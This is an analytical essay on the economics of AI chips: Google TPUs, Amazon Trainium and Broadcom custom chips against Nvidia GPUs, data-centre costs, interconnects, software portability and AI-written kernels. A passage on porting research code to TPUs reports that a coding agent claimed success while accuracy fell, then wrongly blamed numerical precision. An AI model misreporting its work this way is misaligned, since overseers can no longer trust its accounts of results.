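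A larger agreement followed in April 2026. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. An Ironwood chip draws up to 960 watts, and Epoch estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. On that basis, 3.5 gigawatts would power about 1.8 million Ironwoods, enough to pay for the example design fifty times over. Later TPUs will probably draw more power, so the number of chips may be lower.

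Anthropic is also a major user of Amazon's Trainium. In October 2025 Amazon announced that it had built a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic uses to train and run its models. Epoch estimates that Amazon received about as many Trainium2 chips in one quarter of that year.

These contracts show that a demanding customer can train leading models on chips it did not design. But they are weaker evidence of an open market than their size suggests, because Google and Amazon are both investors in Anthropic. Anthropic also had few other ways to get this much capacity quickly, since leading AI companies could not get as many chips of any kind as they wanted.

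OpenAI has become a captive buyer, with a chip developed for its own use. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom has started to ship the first chip it developed with OpenAI. Broadcom expects to supply OpenAI and Anthropic with more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2028, some of it with outside financing. A company no longer needs a cloud business to justify having its own chip, though it does need a very large computing budget.

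Google and Amazon have an advantage that Convex lacked, even when they sell to outsiders. Their own use has already paid for the design, so an outside sale is worthwhile if it covers manufacturing and support. The microprocessor makers of 1990 had a similar advantage, but Google, Amazon and their customers all want the chips for the same purpose.

### Current rates of improvement

The catch-up formula needs a lead and two rates of improvement. For GPUs, Epoch estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. Its comparison of two flagship chips gives a higher rate of about 60% a year, since the H100 of 2022 did seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016. Some of that improvement came from using numbers with fewer bits, and Epoch thinks developers have now used up most of the easy gains from this.

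The TPU's rate of improvement is harder to estimate, and a steady rate would be misleading. In late 2023, Google paid Broadcom about $13,000 for enough TPU v5p capacity to match the computing power of one H100. The price of the same computing power fell to $4,400 with Trillium a year later, then rose slightly to $5,000 with Ironwood. The large drop came while Google was catching up with Nvidia in arithmetic capacity.

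Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, has 2.8 times the performance per dollar of its predecessor, Ironwood, according to Rallies' *Google Launches TPU 8t, 8i Chips Targeting Nvidia’s $193.7B Data Center Market*. That is close to 2.7, the ratio of the 8t's peak speed with 4-bit numbers to Ironwood's with 8-bit numbers. If the 8t is half as fast with 8-bit numbers, the gain when both chips use them would be only about 1.4 times, which is not far from the GPU's usual rate of improvement.

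The next table uses a rate of 32% a year for GPUs and several different rates for specialised chips. An outside customer might get a lead of roughly 1.5 times from a TPU. A lead of 3.4 times comes from comparing the price Google pays Broadcom for Ironwood with the price customers pay Nvidia for the B300.

| Improvement of specialised chips, per year | Years for GPUs to cancel a 1.5-fold lead | Years for GPUs to cancel a 3.4-fold lead |
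|---|---|---|
| 0% (no successor) | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 13 |
| 25% | 7.4 | 22 |
| 32% | Never | Never |

The last row is probably the most accurate for Google, but not for a start-up that can afford to design only one chip. Both kinds of chip come from the same factories, and the same three companies supply nearly all their fast memory. If both kinds keep improving at about the same rate, neither will outpace and displace the other, and buyers will choose on price, supply and software.

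Prices can change much faster than technology. Nvidia could cancel a rival's 1.5-fold lead by cutting its prices by a third, and its gross margin would still be about 62%. It has not needed to, because it can sell nearly everything it makes. It expects a margin of 71% to 72% next quarter, down from 74.8%, but more expensive memory could explain the fall as easily as competition from TPUs.

All these rates are based on peak arithmetic, which is a better guide to training than to inference. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its peak computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Recent chips have therefore improved more at inference than the table implies, so a company that stopped releasing new ones would lose its lead in inference sooner.

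### Rival forecasts

Nvidia expects GPUs to keep dominating. It has raised its forecast of revenue growth for the 2028 financial year to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). It has also increased its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. These commitments are better evidence of its confidence than the forecast, because they would be very expensive if the forecast were wrong.

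Broadcom, which earns money from custom chips, expects them to gain ground. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the quarter to early August, more than three times what it was a year earlier. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, thinks this business could double next year. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* adds that shipments of TPUs and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are increasing.

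Some analysts agree with Broadcom. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that shipments of custom AI chips would grow by 44.6% in 2026 and GPU shipments by 16.1%, with custom chips in 27.8% of AI servers. If both growth rates continued, custom chips would be in half of all AI servers a little over four years later.

The GPU half of that forecast already looks too low. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110% in the year to October 2026. If its shipments had grown by only 16%, revenue per GPU would have had to rise by about 80%, which is hard to believe. UBS's forecast of 3.7 million TPUs in 2026, which MEXC also reports, looks too high. Epoch estimates that Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million in the second and third quarters together, so it would have to ship 2.4 million in the other two to meet the forecast.

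Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which includes some networking chips, has grown from about 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to about 16% in a year. But Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue rose by $56 billion over the same period, while Broadcom's AI chip revenue rose by less than $12 billion. Custom chips are gaining on Nvidia's slowly in revenue, and hardly at all in computing power if the TPU is typical. Both companies can therefore be right about their own sales for several more years, as long as total spending keeps rising.

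### If AI spending fell

GPUs and custom chips now depend on the same budgets. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and a few companies account for most of it. Futurum Research's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* (2026) notes that Broadcom relies on a small number of customers and that its financing is becoming more complex. Minisupercomputer firms, by contrast, sold to car makers, oil companies and universities, whose budgets did not all fall at once.

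Some of the largest contracts depend on continued growth. According to Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*, Broadcom disclosed in a filing that Anthropic's use of the new TPU capacity depends on Anthropic's commercial success. Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time was more than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Tan raised a more immediate concern with analysts, telling them that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" but that he was not sure customers would be able to install the chips on time.

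A slump on the scale of 1988 would hurt some designers more than others. Google could lose 90% of its TPU volume and still receive 80,000 chips a quarter, more than twice the break-even in the example. Meta and Microsoft, which have much smaller programmes, would find it easier to cancel their designs and buy GPUs, especially if Nvidia cut its prices to clear its stock. Start-ups would be in the most danger, as they were in the 1980s.

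At its present margin, Nvidia's gross profit would cover its operating expenses until revenue fell by almost 90%. Its commitments to suppliers are the greater risk, because they equal three quarters of revenue at the $130 billion it expects next quarter. In a sudden slump, Nvidia might have to pay for parts it could not sell.

There was little sign of such a slump in 2026. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. This makes an early fall in spending less likely, though demand might fall if AI companies had to raise prices to cover the full cost of their hardware.

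Even a severe slump would not automatically restore the microprocessor's old advantage. Nvidia's data-centre revenue would have to fall by more than 90% to match its revenue from all its other chips. After a smaller fall, data centres would still be full of accelerators that their owners had already paid for, and anyone who wanted cheap computing for AI could rent those before turning to a PC processor.

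## Memory, networks and software around the chip

A company with a cheaper AI chip still has to buy fast memory for it, connect thousands of the chips to each other and get customers to move their programs. Accelerators account for only about two fifths of the cost of building an AI data centre, which limits how much any new chip can save.

### What an AI data centre costs

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, reports the broker Bernstein's estimate that a rack of 72 GPUs in an Nvidia GB200 data centre costs about $5.9 million, including its share of the building and the power supply. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of the GPU in these racks. The next table combines the two estimates. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the stacked memory beside the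 processor, and packaging is the process of joining the two.

| Part | Cost per rack | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU: processor silicon | $65,000 | 1% |
| GPU: high-bandwidth memory | $209,000 | 4% |
| GPU: packaging, including failures | $151,000 | 3% |
| GPU: other parts | $36,000 | 1% |
| GPU: difference between production cost and price | $1.84 million | 31% |
| Network | $770,000 | 13% |
| CPUs, storage and other computing hardware | $330,000 | 6% |
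| Power supply and cooling | $1.9 million | 32% |
| Building and other infrastructure | $600,000 | 10% |

Several of these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI puts the loss from failed packaging at $420 to $1,700 per GPU, and the figure for the building is what remains after subtracting the other items. Estimates of the total also vary. Bernstein estimates $35 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, while Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion. Nvidia has mentioned $50 billion to $60 billion, but Bernstein thinks Nvidia had later, more expensive systems in mind.

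Amdahl's law applies to costs as well as running times. If a rival gave its chips away, a rack would still cost $3.6 million, so the customer would get only about 1.6 times as much computing for the money. If the free chips did half as much work per rack, the customer would need two racks, which at $7.2 million would cost more than one rack at Nvidia's full price. In Bernstein's more realistic case, the rival earns a gross margin of 50% instead of Nvidia's 70%, and the same budget buys about 19% more racks.

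Electricity is a smaller part of a data centre's cost than people often assume. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, with construction and hardware spread over their useful lives. Using its assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71% and 14% extra for cooling and other losses, electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of that, or 7%. But a chip that uses more power for the same work also needs more transformers, generators and cooling, which are among the largest costs in the table.

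Within the GPU, memory costs more than three times as much as the processor silicon, which fits Hamrick's 1990 argument about departmental computers. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025 across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, while the processor silicon stayed at 13% to 14%.

Nvidia's newest racks continue the trend. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs costs $7.8 million, excluding any building or power supply, and contains about $2 million of memory. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* puts the memory for two GPUs and the CPU that serves them at $24,297, or about $875,000 per rack. Tom's Hardware puts the rack's flash storage at $1 million or more, which would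 account for most of the difference between the two memory figures.

### The job of each part

Training needs a lot of memory because the chip has to store more than the model. A common method keeps 16 bytes for each parameter, which hold the weight, its gradient (how much changing the weight affects the error) and three higher-precision numbers that the program uses to update the weight. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 128 gigabytes this way, or two thirds of the memory of a B200. The rest holds intermediate results from the forward pass, which the backward pass needs. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 1,120 gigabytes, so the program has to spread it over at least six B200s.

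Memory must also be fast. Each HBM stack has about a thousand data wires, far more than a circuit board could carry to a distant socket. Manufacturers therefore put the stacks within millimetres of the processor and connect them through tiny silicon bridges. This is the packaging in the table. If it fails, the manufacturer has to discard the processor and the memory together.

In NVIDIA's Rubin rack, the company's own NVLink connections join the 72 GPUs, and InfiniBand (a fast network for supercomputers) or Ethernet connects the rack to others. The rack's 36 CPUs run the main program, prepare the training text and launch tasks on the GPUs. Storage holds the text and copies of the partly trained model, saved regularly so that training can resume after a failure. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. The rest goes to other equipment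 and to losses in cooling and power conversion.

### Communication in one training step

Suppose that each of 72 GPUs holds a full copy of the 8-billion-parameter model. In every step, each GPU trains on its own 32,768 tokens of text, and then all of them have to agree on how to change the weights:

1. Each GPU calculates 8 billion gradients. At two bytes each, they take up 16 gigabytes.
2. The GPUs form a ring and divide the list of gradients into 72 parts. Each GPU sends one part to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After 71 rounds, each GPU has the complete total for one part.
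3. The completed parts go round the ring in another 71 rounds, until every GPU has all of them.
4. Every GPU makes the same changes to its copy of the weights.

Each GPU therefore sends 2 × 71/72 × 16 = 31.6 gigabytes per step, and receives as much.

The arithmetic takes six operations per parameter for each token, because each of the three matrix multiplications needs one multiplication and one addition per weight. That makes 6 × 8 billion parameters × 32,768 tokens, or about 1.6 million billion operations. A GPU that sustains 1,000 teraflops completes them in 1.6 seconds.

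| Connection | Speed in each direction | Time to exchange gradients | Share of the step spent on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink (B200) | 900 gigabytes per second | 0.035 seconds | 98% |
| 400-gigabit data-centre Ethernet | 50 gigabytes per second | 0.63 seconds | 71% |
| 10-gigabit Ethernet | 1.25 gigabytes per second | 25 seconds | 6% |
| 1-gigabit office Ethernet | 0.125 gigabytes per second | 4.2 minutes | 0.6% |

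The table assumes the connections run at full speed and the GPUs finish the arithmetic before they send anything. Real programs start sending the gradients of the last layers while still computing those of earlier layers. The backward pass lasts about a second here, so the 400-gigabit network could send most of the gradients in that time. For a model of this size, good Ethernet is nearly enough, but over office Ethernet the GPUs would be idle almost all the time. Giving each GPU more text per step would help, because the amount of gradient data stays the same, but very large steps eventually make training less efficient. Exchanging gradients less often also helps, and some groups do this to train over the internet.

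A model that is too big for one chip needs much better connections. If eight GPUs split every layer of a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, they have to add their partial results together twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, which makes 320 exchanges. When each token is a row of 8,192 numbers and the GPUs process 8,192 tokens, each exchange involves a matrix of 134 megabytes, and each GPU sends about 75 gigabytes in all.

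The arithmetic for those tokens takes about 0.43 seconds. The exchanges take 0.08 seconds over NVLink but 1.5 seconds over 400-gigabit Ethernet, more than three times as long as the arithmetic. Processing more text per step does not help, because the data to exchange grows with it. The exchanges are also hard to overlap with the arithmetic, since a layer can't start until it has the previous layer's result. Developers therefore try to keep this kind of communication within a group of closely connected chips and use the slower network for gradients.

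Specialised chips have had an advantage in sending small messages, for which the delay before data starts to arrive matters more than the speed of the link. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that this delay is several times longer on Blackwell's NVLink than on the links between TPUs or Trainium chips. Rubin reduces it by cutting the number of messages GPUs exchange for each transfer.

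### The same few suppliers

The workstation makers of 1990 bought the same ordinary memory chips as PC makers, so PC buyers helped to pay for the factories. Data-centre GPUs have no such advantage over specialised AI chips. TSMC makes the processors for both. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the three manufacturers of HBM, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Epoch AI tracks how much of the world's advanced chip, memory and packaging capacity goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and lists the same components for all four.

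Their spending on these components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for $20 billion of the increase. A shortage of HBM therefore limits production of both GPUs and TPUs. A company that orders early and pays in advance is likely to get more of it, whichever kind of chip it makes, which favours Nvidia and Google over a start-up with a better design.

A designer who gives up the speed of HBM for ordinary memory can no longer count on saving much money per gigabyte. Epoch AI's figure for the B200 works out at about $15 per gigabyte of HBM. AI companies are buying so much memory of every kind that contract prices for DDR5, the memory in new PCs, have reached $12 to $16 per gigabyte, according to Tom's Hardware. The two figures come from different dates, however, and HBM has probably become more expensive too.

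American export controls cut Huawei off from most of these suppliers. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) explain that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks reach their intended specification. Nvidia sorts only its processors by quality, but Huawei also sorts its memory and pairs the weaker memory with the weaker processors, so the Ascend 950 comes in many versions. Huawei can sell the weaker versions because its Chinese customers have limited access to Nvidia's chips.

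### Moving programs in the 1980s

A customer who bought a Convex in 1986 usually had a library of Fortran programs from a VAX. Fortran had an official standard, and most differences between manufacturers' versions were small. The vectorising compiler translated suitable loops into vector instructions, so the programmer did not have to change the source code. Programmers could add hints where the compiler could not determine whether to vectorise a loop, usually as comments, which other compilers ignored.

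Users could therefore move the same source code back to a scalar processor. When a faster workstation came out, they recompiled the program for it, and Unix gave them familiar commands and file handling. Dongarra's n=100 results show how well this worked, since every computer in his table ran the same unaltered Fortran.

A program that ran fast on one computer did not always run fast on another, because code arranged for long vectors often used a cache poorly. Many scientific programs avoided this problem by leaving the heavy arithmetic to a standard set of routines, the Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms. Each manufacturer wrote its own fast version, so customers who moved to a new computer did not have to tune these routines themselves.

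Moving to a minisupercomputer was probably harder than leaving one, because many programs, like those of Ardent's customers, gained little from vector hardware, while a workstation ran almost any Fortran reasonably fast. Portable software had helped Convex and Alliant take customers from DEC, but it helped IBM and Hewlett-Packard even more when they later took those customers away.

### CUDA and the software above it

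Most AI researchers now write similarly portable code. A single line of PyTorch, a Python library that began at Facebook, can multiply two matrices on any chip that PyTorch supports. The library passes the work to a kernel, a small program for one operation on one type of chip. Kernels do the same job as the tuned routines of the 1980s, and they account for most of the difficulty of changing chips.

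| Software | What the programmer writes | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | A network, as operations on whole matrices | Most AI accelerators, through separate software for each |
| JAX (from Google) | A network, as functions for a compiler to translate | TPUs, GPUs and CPUs |
| Triton (from OpenAI) | A kernel, as operations on small blocks of numbers | GPUs from several makers and some specialised chips |
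| CUDA (from Nvidia) | A kernel, as instructions for individual threads | Nvidia GPUs |

CUDA is also the name of Nvidia's collection of compilers, libraries and tools. Other manufacturers have their own languages for writing kernels. *MaxKernel* (2026), a paper on writing TPU code, lists Pallas for Google's chips and the Neuron Kernel Interface for Amazon's.

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes the work of supporting several kinds of chip at Meta, which uses GPUs from Nvidia and AMD and its own accelerator, MTIA. An expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one kind of chip. Meta's advertising models use over 200 operations just to prepare their data. Writing kernels for all of these operations on three kinds of chip would take one expert 1,200 to 4,800 weeks, or 23 to 92 years, and a new generation of hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months.

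A single missing kernel can slow a service considerably, even if it handles only a minor step. The problem is rarely matrix multiplication, which every chip maker tunes first. If the accelerator cannot run a small step in preparing the data, for example, Meta has to run it on separate CPU servers and send the results over the network. For one model, this raised the time within which 99% of requests finish from 61 to 97 milliseconds, close to the limit of about 100 for such a service.

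Kernel programmers in at least one large company are becoming less dependent on CUDA. Meta has over 8,000 Triton kernels, more than it has in CUDA, and the Triton compiler can target all three kinds of chip that Meta uses. But Triton code that runs on a chip may not run fast, because the best way to divide up the work depends on the chip's memory.

Nvidia's customers also have to rewrite code. According to Ibarra and colleagues, the fastest matrix kernels for the H100 generation did not run on Blackwell at all, so engineers had to write new ones. Rubin can use Blackwell's kernels, but the generation after it, Feynman, will require another rewrite. Staying with Nvidia therefore avoids some of the work of changing chips, though less than CUDA's reputation implies. Nvidia and the large community around it do much of the rewriting for customers.

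### Moves between chips

New models regularly test each manufacturer's software. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V4 models in April 2026. The day after the release, AMD's MI355X, a GPU, produced about 20 tokens per second running V4-Pro. Twenty-six days after the release, it produced 2,256 on the same hardware with better software, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*. The first version was so slow that the 110-fold gain is a poor measure of the chip, but a customer who had tested that version would have rejected it. Nvidia's software also had problems with V4, and SemiAnalysis fixed part of it.

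Huawei's Ascend chips are a better test of a move away from GPUs. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) describes running two versions of a smaller V4 model on 16 Ascend 910 chips. Yu had to make twelve changes to Huawei's adaptation of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Some faults stopped the program with an error message, but another corrupted the output without warning when the model was split into two stages. Yu also had to turn off several features that would have made the program faster, and the chips sometimes crashed under sustained load. The port was slow and laborious but correct, since one of the models matched or exceeded its reference results on a test of questions about images.

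The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* summarises a 2025 Financial Times report that Chinese regulators had encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

Inference went better. TrendForce (2026) reported that Ascend chips could run V4 on the day of its release, whereas chips from Nvidia's rivals had usually taken months to support a new model. Huawei said that working closely with DeepSeek before the release had significantly improved inference on its chips, according to the South China Morning Post. In September DeepSeek published Ascend versions of its main kernel libraries. In December the company said that its Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic from V4.1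 Flash users, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the chips generated about 138 tokens per second for each request and typically began to answer in 0.28 seconds. DeepSeek chose the sample, and it had already processed most of the input text for earlier requests, which helps the chips begin answering quickly.

Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Yu's experience three months earlier suggests otherwise, but he used an older chip and had no team of kernel engineers, so each account may be right about its own case. Both concern inference, which needs only the forward pass and where a fault affects some answers. In training, a small numerical fault can build up over weeks. The South China Morning Post noted in its report on V4 that leading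 Chinese models still depended on American chips for training, and DeepSeek's published code for Ascend is not yet evidence that this has changed.

### Chip code written by AI

AI agents are well suited to writing kernels because a program can check the results. The agent writes a kernel, compares its output with that of a slow but reliable version, measures its speed and tries again. Meta's KernelEvolve works this way. It produced correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on each of Meta's three kinds of chip, and cut development time from weeks to hours. Its kernels ran up to 17 times as fast as the standard PyTorch versions.

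Meta's own accelerator was the hardest case, because little has been published about programming it, so a language model cannot have learned much about it in training. Meta let the agents search its internal documents for the missing information. This approach matters to new chip makers, who might otherwise be at a permanent disadvantage against Nvidia, which has years of published CUDA examples.

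The largest reported gains are over untuned code. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write three kernels for the B200 without any hand-written CUDA. The kernels were 93, 181 and 1,101 times as fast as plain, untuned PyTorch reference versions. They also beat the kernels in FlashInfer, which is a better test because people use that library in practice. The agents used about 1.9 billion tokens, which would cost $3,800 at an assumed average price of $2 per million, much less than several weeks of an expert's time.

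Porting a whole project is harder. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, port ten PyTorch research projects from an Nvidia L4 GPU to a small Google TPU. Nine eventually ran to completion, and eight preserved the original result. The agent typically took just under two hours and used about $10 worth of tokens per project. People had to step in 2.4 times per project on average.

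Of the 70 attempts, 53 failed, and almost half of the failures produced no error message. The most common cause was a mismatch with the TPU's compiler, which prepares a fixed plan for each size of matrix. Programs that kept changing the sizes made it recompile repeatedly, and some steps took tens of times as long. Only three of the finished projects trained both faster and more cheaply than on the GPU. A TPU run cost from about half to 3.6 times as much as the GPU run.

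A port can reduce a model's accuracy even when the agent reports success. In one case, a language model reached 86.54% accuracy on a single TPU chip, almost exactly the GPU's 86.53%, but only 84.89% on four chips. Training programs often limit the size of each update so that a few odd examples cannot change the model too much. The GPU applied this limit once, to the combined update from 32 examples, whereas each of the four TPU chips applied it to its own update from eight examples before the chips combined their results. When the researchers asked for an explanation, the agent blamed the TPU's lower numerical precision, although the single-chip run had used the same precision without losing accuracy.

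Such a mistake costs little in a small experiment but far more in a large training run. Ibarra and colleagues put the owner's cost of a GB300 GPU at $2.36 an hour, so a month of training on 10,000 of them costs about $17 million. A developer would want to run the old and new versions side by side for a while before trusting an AI-written port with a run of that size. This testing will probably remain expensive even after AI has made ports cheap to write.

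Better software from the manufacturers may help as much as agents do. In October 2026 Google and Meta released TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch treat a TPU more like a GPU. Sun and colleagues tried it on one project. The agent had to add only 28 lines of working code, and training on the TPU was 1.86 times as fast as on the GPU and cost 25% less. The trained model's accuracy was 0.16 percentage points lower, which could easily be chance.

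### Whom cheaper porting helps

Cheaper porting changes little for Google and Amazon. In the earlier example of a custom chip, design cost $1 billion, half of it for software and the systems around the chip. Cutting that $500 million in half would lower the break-even from 36,000 chips to 27,000, but Google receives hundreds of thousands of chips a quarter, far more than either figure. The saving is more useful to companies such as Meta, whose chips have fewer users, and to start-ups in the position Graphcore was in.

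Nvidia has the most customers to lose from portable software, but it also benefits. Agents can rewrite kernels for Feynman as well as for a TPU, and a customer who has moved to Trainium can use the same tools to move back. DeepSeek's published inference code supports both Ascend and Blackwell, so other companies can use it without committing to either. As Unix did in the 1980s, portable software makes it easier for customers to switch vendors, so price and supply matter more.

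The tools also work for chips not designed for data centres. *KForge* (2026) used two cooperating agents to write kernels for hardware from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. One of its targets was Intel's Arc B580, a gaming card for home PCs, which had no comparable hand-tuned code. Small developers writing software for such chips could never have paid experts to spend years on kernels. Agents can now do much of that work, but the card still has the memory and network connection of a PC.

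## Whether mass-market chips could take over AI training

Gaming GPUs are the closest modern counterpart to the workstation microprocessor. PC processors sell in larger numbers, but they are much slower at multiplying matrices. A 16-core PC processor peaks at about 5 teraflops with 32-bit numbers, whereas Nvidia's RTX 5090, the fastest gaming card on sale in 2026, reaches about 210 teraflops with the 16-bit numbers common in training. The card belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the B300, a data-centre GPU, and runs much of the same software.

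### A gaming card against a data-centre GPU

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999. In 2026 it cost at least $5,000, according to *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* (Tom's Hardware). The table uses both prices and Epoch AI's estimate of $43,000 for the B300.

| | RTX 5090 | B300 | Cost per unit, RTX 5090 at $1,999 | Cost per unit, RTX 5090 at $5,000 | Cost per unit, B300 |
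|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (teraflops) | 210 | 2,500 | $9.50 | $24 | $17 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 32 | 288 | $62 | $156 | $149 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1.8 | 8 | $1,110 | $2,780 | $5,380 |
| Link to other GPUs (gigabytes per second, each way) | 64 | 900 | $31 | $78 | $48 |

At its launch price, the gaming card was cheaper than the B300 on every measure. At $5,000, it costs more per unit of arithmetic, memory capacity and link bandwidth, and is cheaper only per unit of memory bandwidth. The card draws up to 575 watts and the B300 draws 1,400, but the B300 does about five times as much arithmetic per watt.

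Workstations were getting cheaper when they took over the minisupercomputer's work, but gaming cards are getting more expensive. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. In Germany the cheapest RTX 5090 cost over €5,200 in September, about 2.5 times the list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). At that price, money spent on an RTX 5090 buys about 60% less arithmetic than it did at launch. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, blames a lack of discounts and the rising cost of memory. The next generation may not arrive until 2027, according to a rumour reported in TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch*.

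If the memory shortage ends, the card could return to $1,999, and arithmetic on it would then cost a little over half as much as on the B300. That is a useful saving, but much smaller than the one offered by IBM's POWERstation 530, which matched a Convex C-210 at about a fifteenth of the price.

Desktop computers with a large shared memory offer a different compromise. Nvidia's DGX Spark, launched in October 2025 at $3,999, has 128 gigabytes of memory that its CPU and GPU share. That is $31 per gigabyte, a fifth of the B300's figure. However, the memory is the kind found in laptops and has a bandwidth of only 0.27 terabytes per second, so the computer can hold a large model but runs it slowly.

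### Limits that Nvidia chose

Some of the gaming card's weaknesses are commercial decisions. NVIDIA's licence for its GeForce gaming card drivers bans commercial hosting and use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. The 2025 version keeps the ban on data centres. The licence deters cloud companies from renting out gaming cards by the thousand, though a company can still put them in its office PCs.

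Nvidia also removed the connector for NVLink, a direct link between cards, from the successors to its RTX 3090 of 2020, so two of these newer cards in one PC have to communicate through the slower slots on the circuit board. The RTX 5090's matrix units run at half speed when they add up results in 32-bit precision, as training programs usually require. Nvidia's professional cards with the same chip run at full speed and have up to 96 gigabytes of memory.

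Sun didn't sell minisupercomputers, so it had every reason to make its workstations as fast as it could. Nvidia gets most of its revenue from data centres and would lose money if its gaming cards could do the same work as its data-centre chips. Intel has much less data-centre GPU business to lose and could sell a card without Nvidia's speed limits. Removing those limits from the RTX 5090 would cut its cost per teraflop to about $12 at today's price, but the card would still have a ninth of the B300's memory.

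### Running models at home

Inference needs much less hardware than training. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open models that could run on one RTX 5090 trailed the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. The lag was 6 to 7 months on three measures based on test questions and 12 months on a fourth based on which answers people prefer. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

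Epoch AI assumed that the whole model has to fit in the card's memory. A parameter stored at 4 bits takes up about 0.54 bytes including overheads. With space set aside for the text in progress and for the software, the card has room for about 40 billion parameters. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning needs more than twice as much space for its text, which cuts the limit to about 25 billion.

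Small models are improving quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* finds that the best open model a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory can run scored 4.7 times as high on a widely used index in May 2026 as in May 2024. The gain came entirely from software, though it does not mean that the models became 4.7 times as useful. By May 2026, Qwen3.6 27B, a model with only 27 billion parameters, had nearly the top score on the list.

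Memory bandwidth determines how fast such a model can answer one person, because the processor must read every weight the model uses to produce each token. The weights of a model with 30 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so an RTX 5090 can produce at most 110 tokens per second, a DGX Spark 17, and an ordinary PC with a fast CPU about 6. Mixture-of-experts models run several times faster because they read fewer weights per token.

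A data centre can read a model's weights once and use them for dozens of customers at the same time. Hamrick's point about idle workstations is therefore even stronger for local AI. An RTX 5090 that costs $5,000 and lasts four years costs $3.42 a day. If its owner generates text for one hour a day, a million tokens cost about $9, including electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. In the test by Ibarra and colleagues, Google's Ironwood produced a million tokens for about 18 cents. Cloud customers pay more than that, but the gap between 18 cents and $9 leaves plenty of room for profit. For a gamer who already owns the card, the only extra cost is electricity, about 25 cents per million tokens.

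Running AI models locally has not visibly reduced demand for data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Local models may have absorbed some demand, but too little to be noticeable amid this growth.

### CPUs for AI agents

AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps and run other programs as they do so, could increase demand for general-purpose chips. The model runs on an accelerator, but the compilers, browsers and databases it uses run on CPUs. Suppose a coding agent generates text for two minutes and then tests its code for one minute on four CPU cores. If an accelerator generates text for 64 agents at once, another 32 agents are using 128 cores for testing at any moment. Nvidia's Rubin rack has one 88-core CPU for every two GPUs, or 44 cores per GPU,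 so the agents would need about three times as many cores per GPU.

In this example, CPUs add to the demand for accelerators instead of replacing them. An accelerator twice as fast would need 256 cores, because agents would spend less time generating text and a larger share of their time testing.

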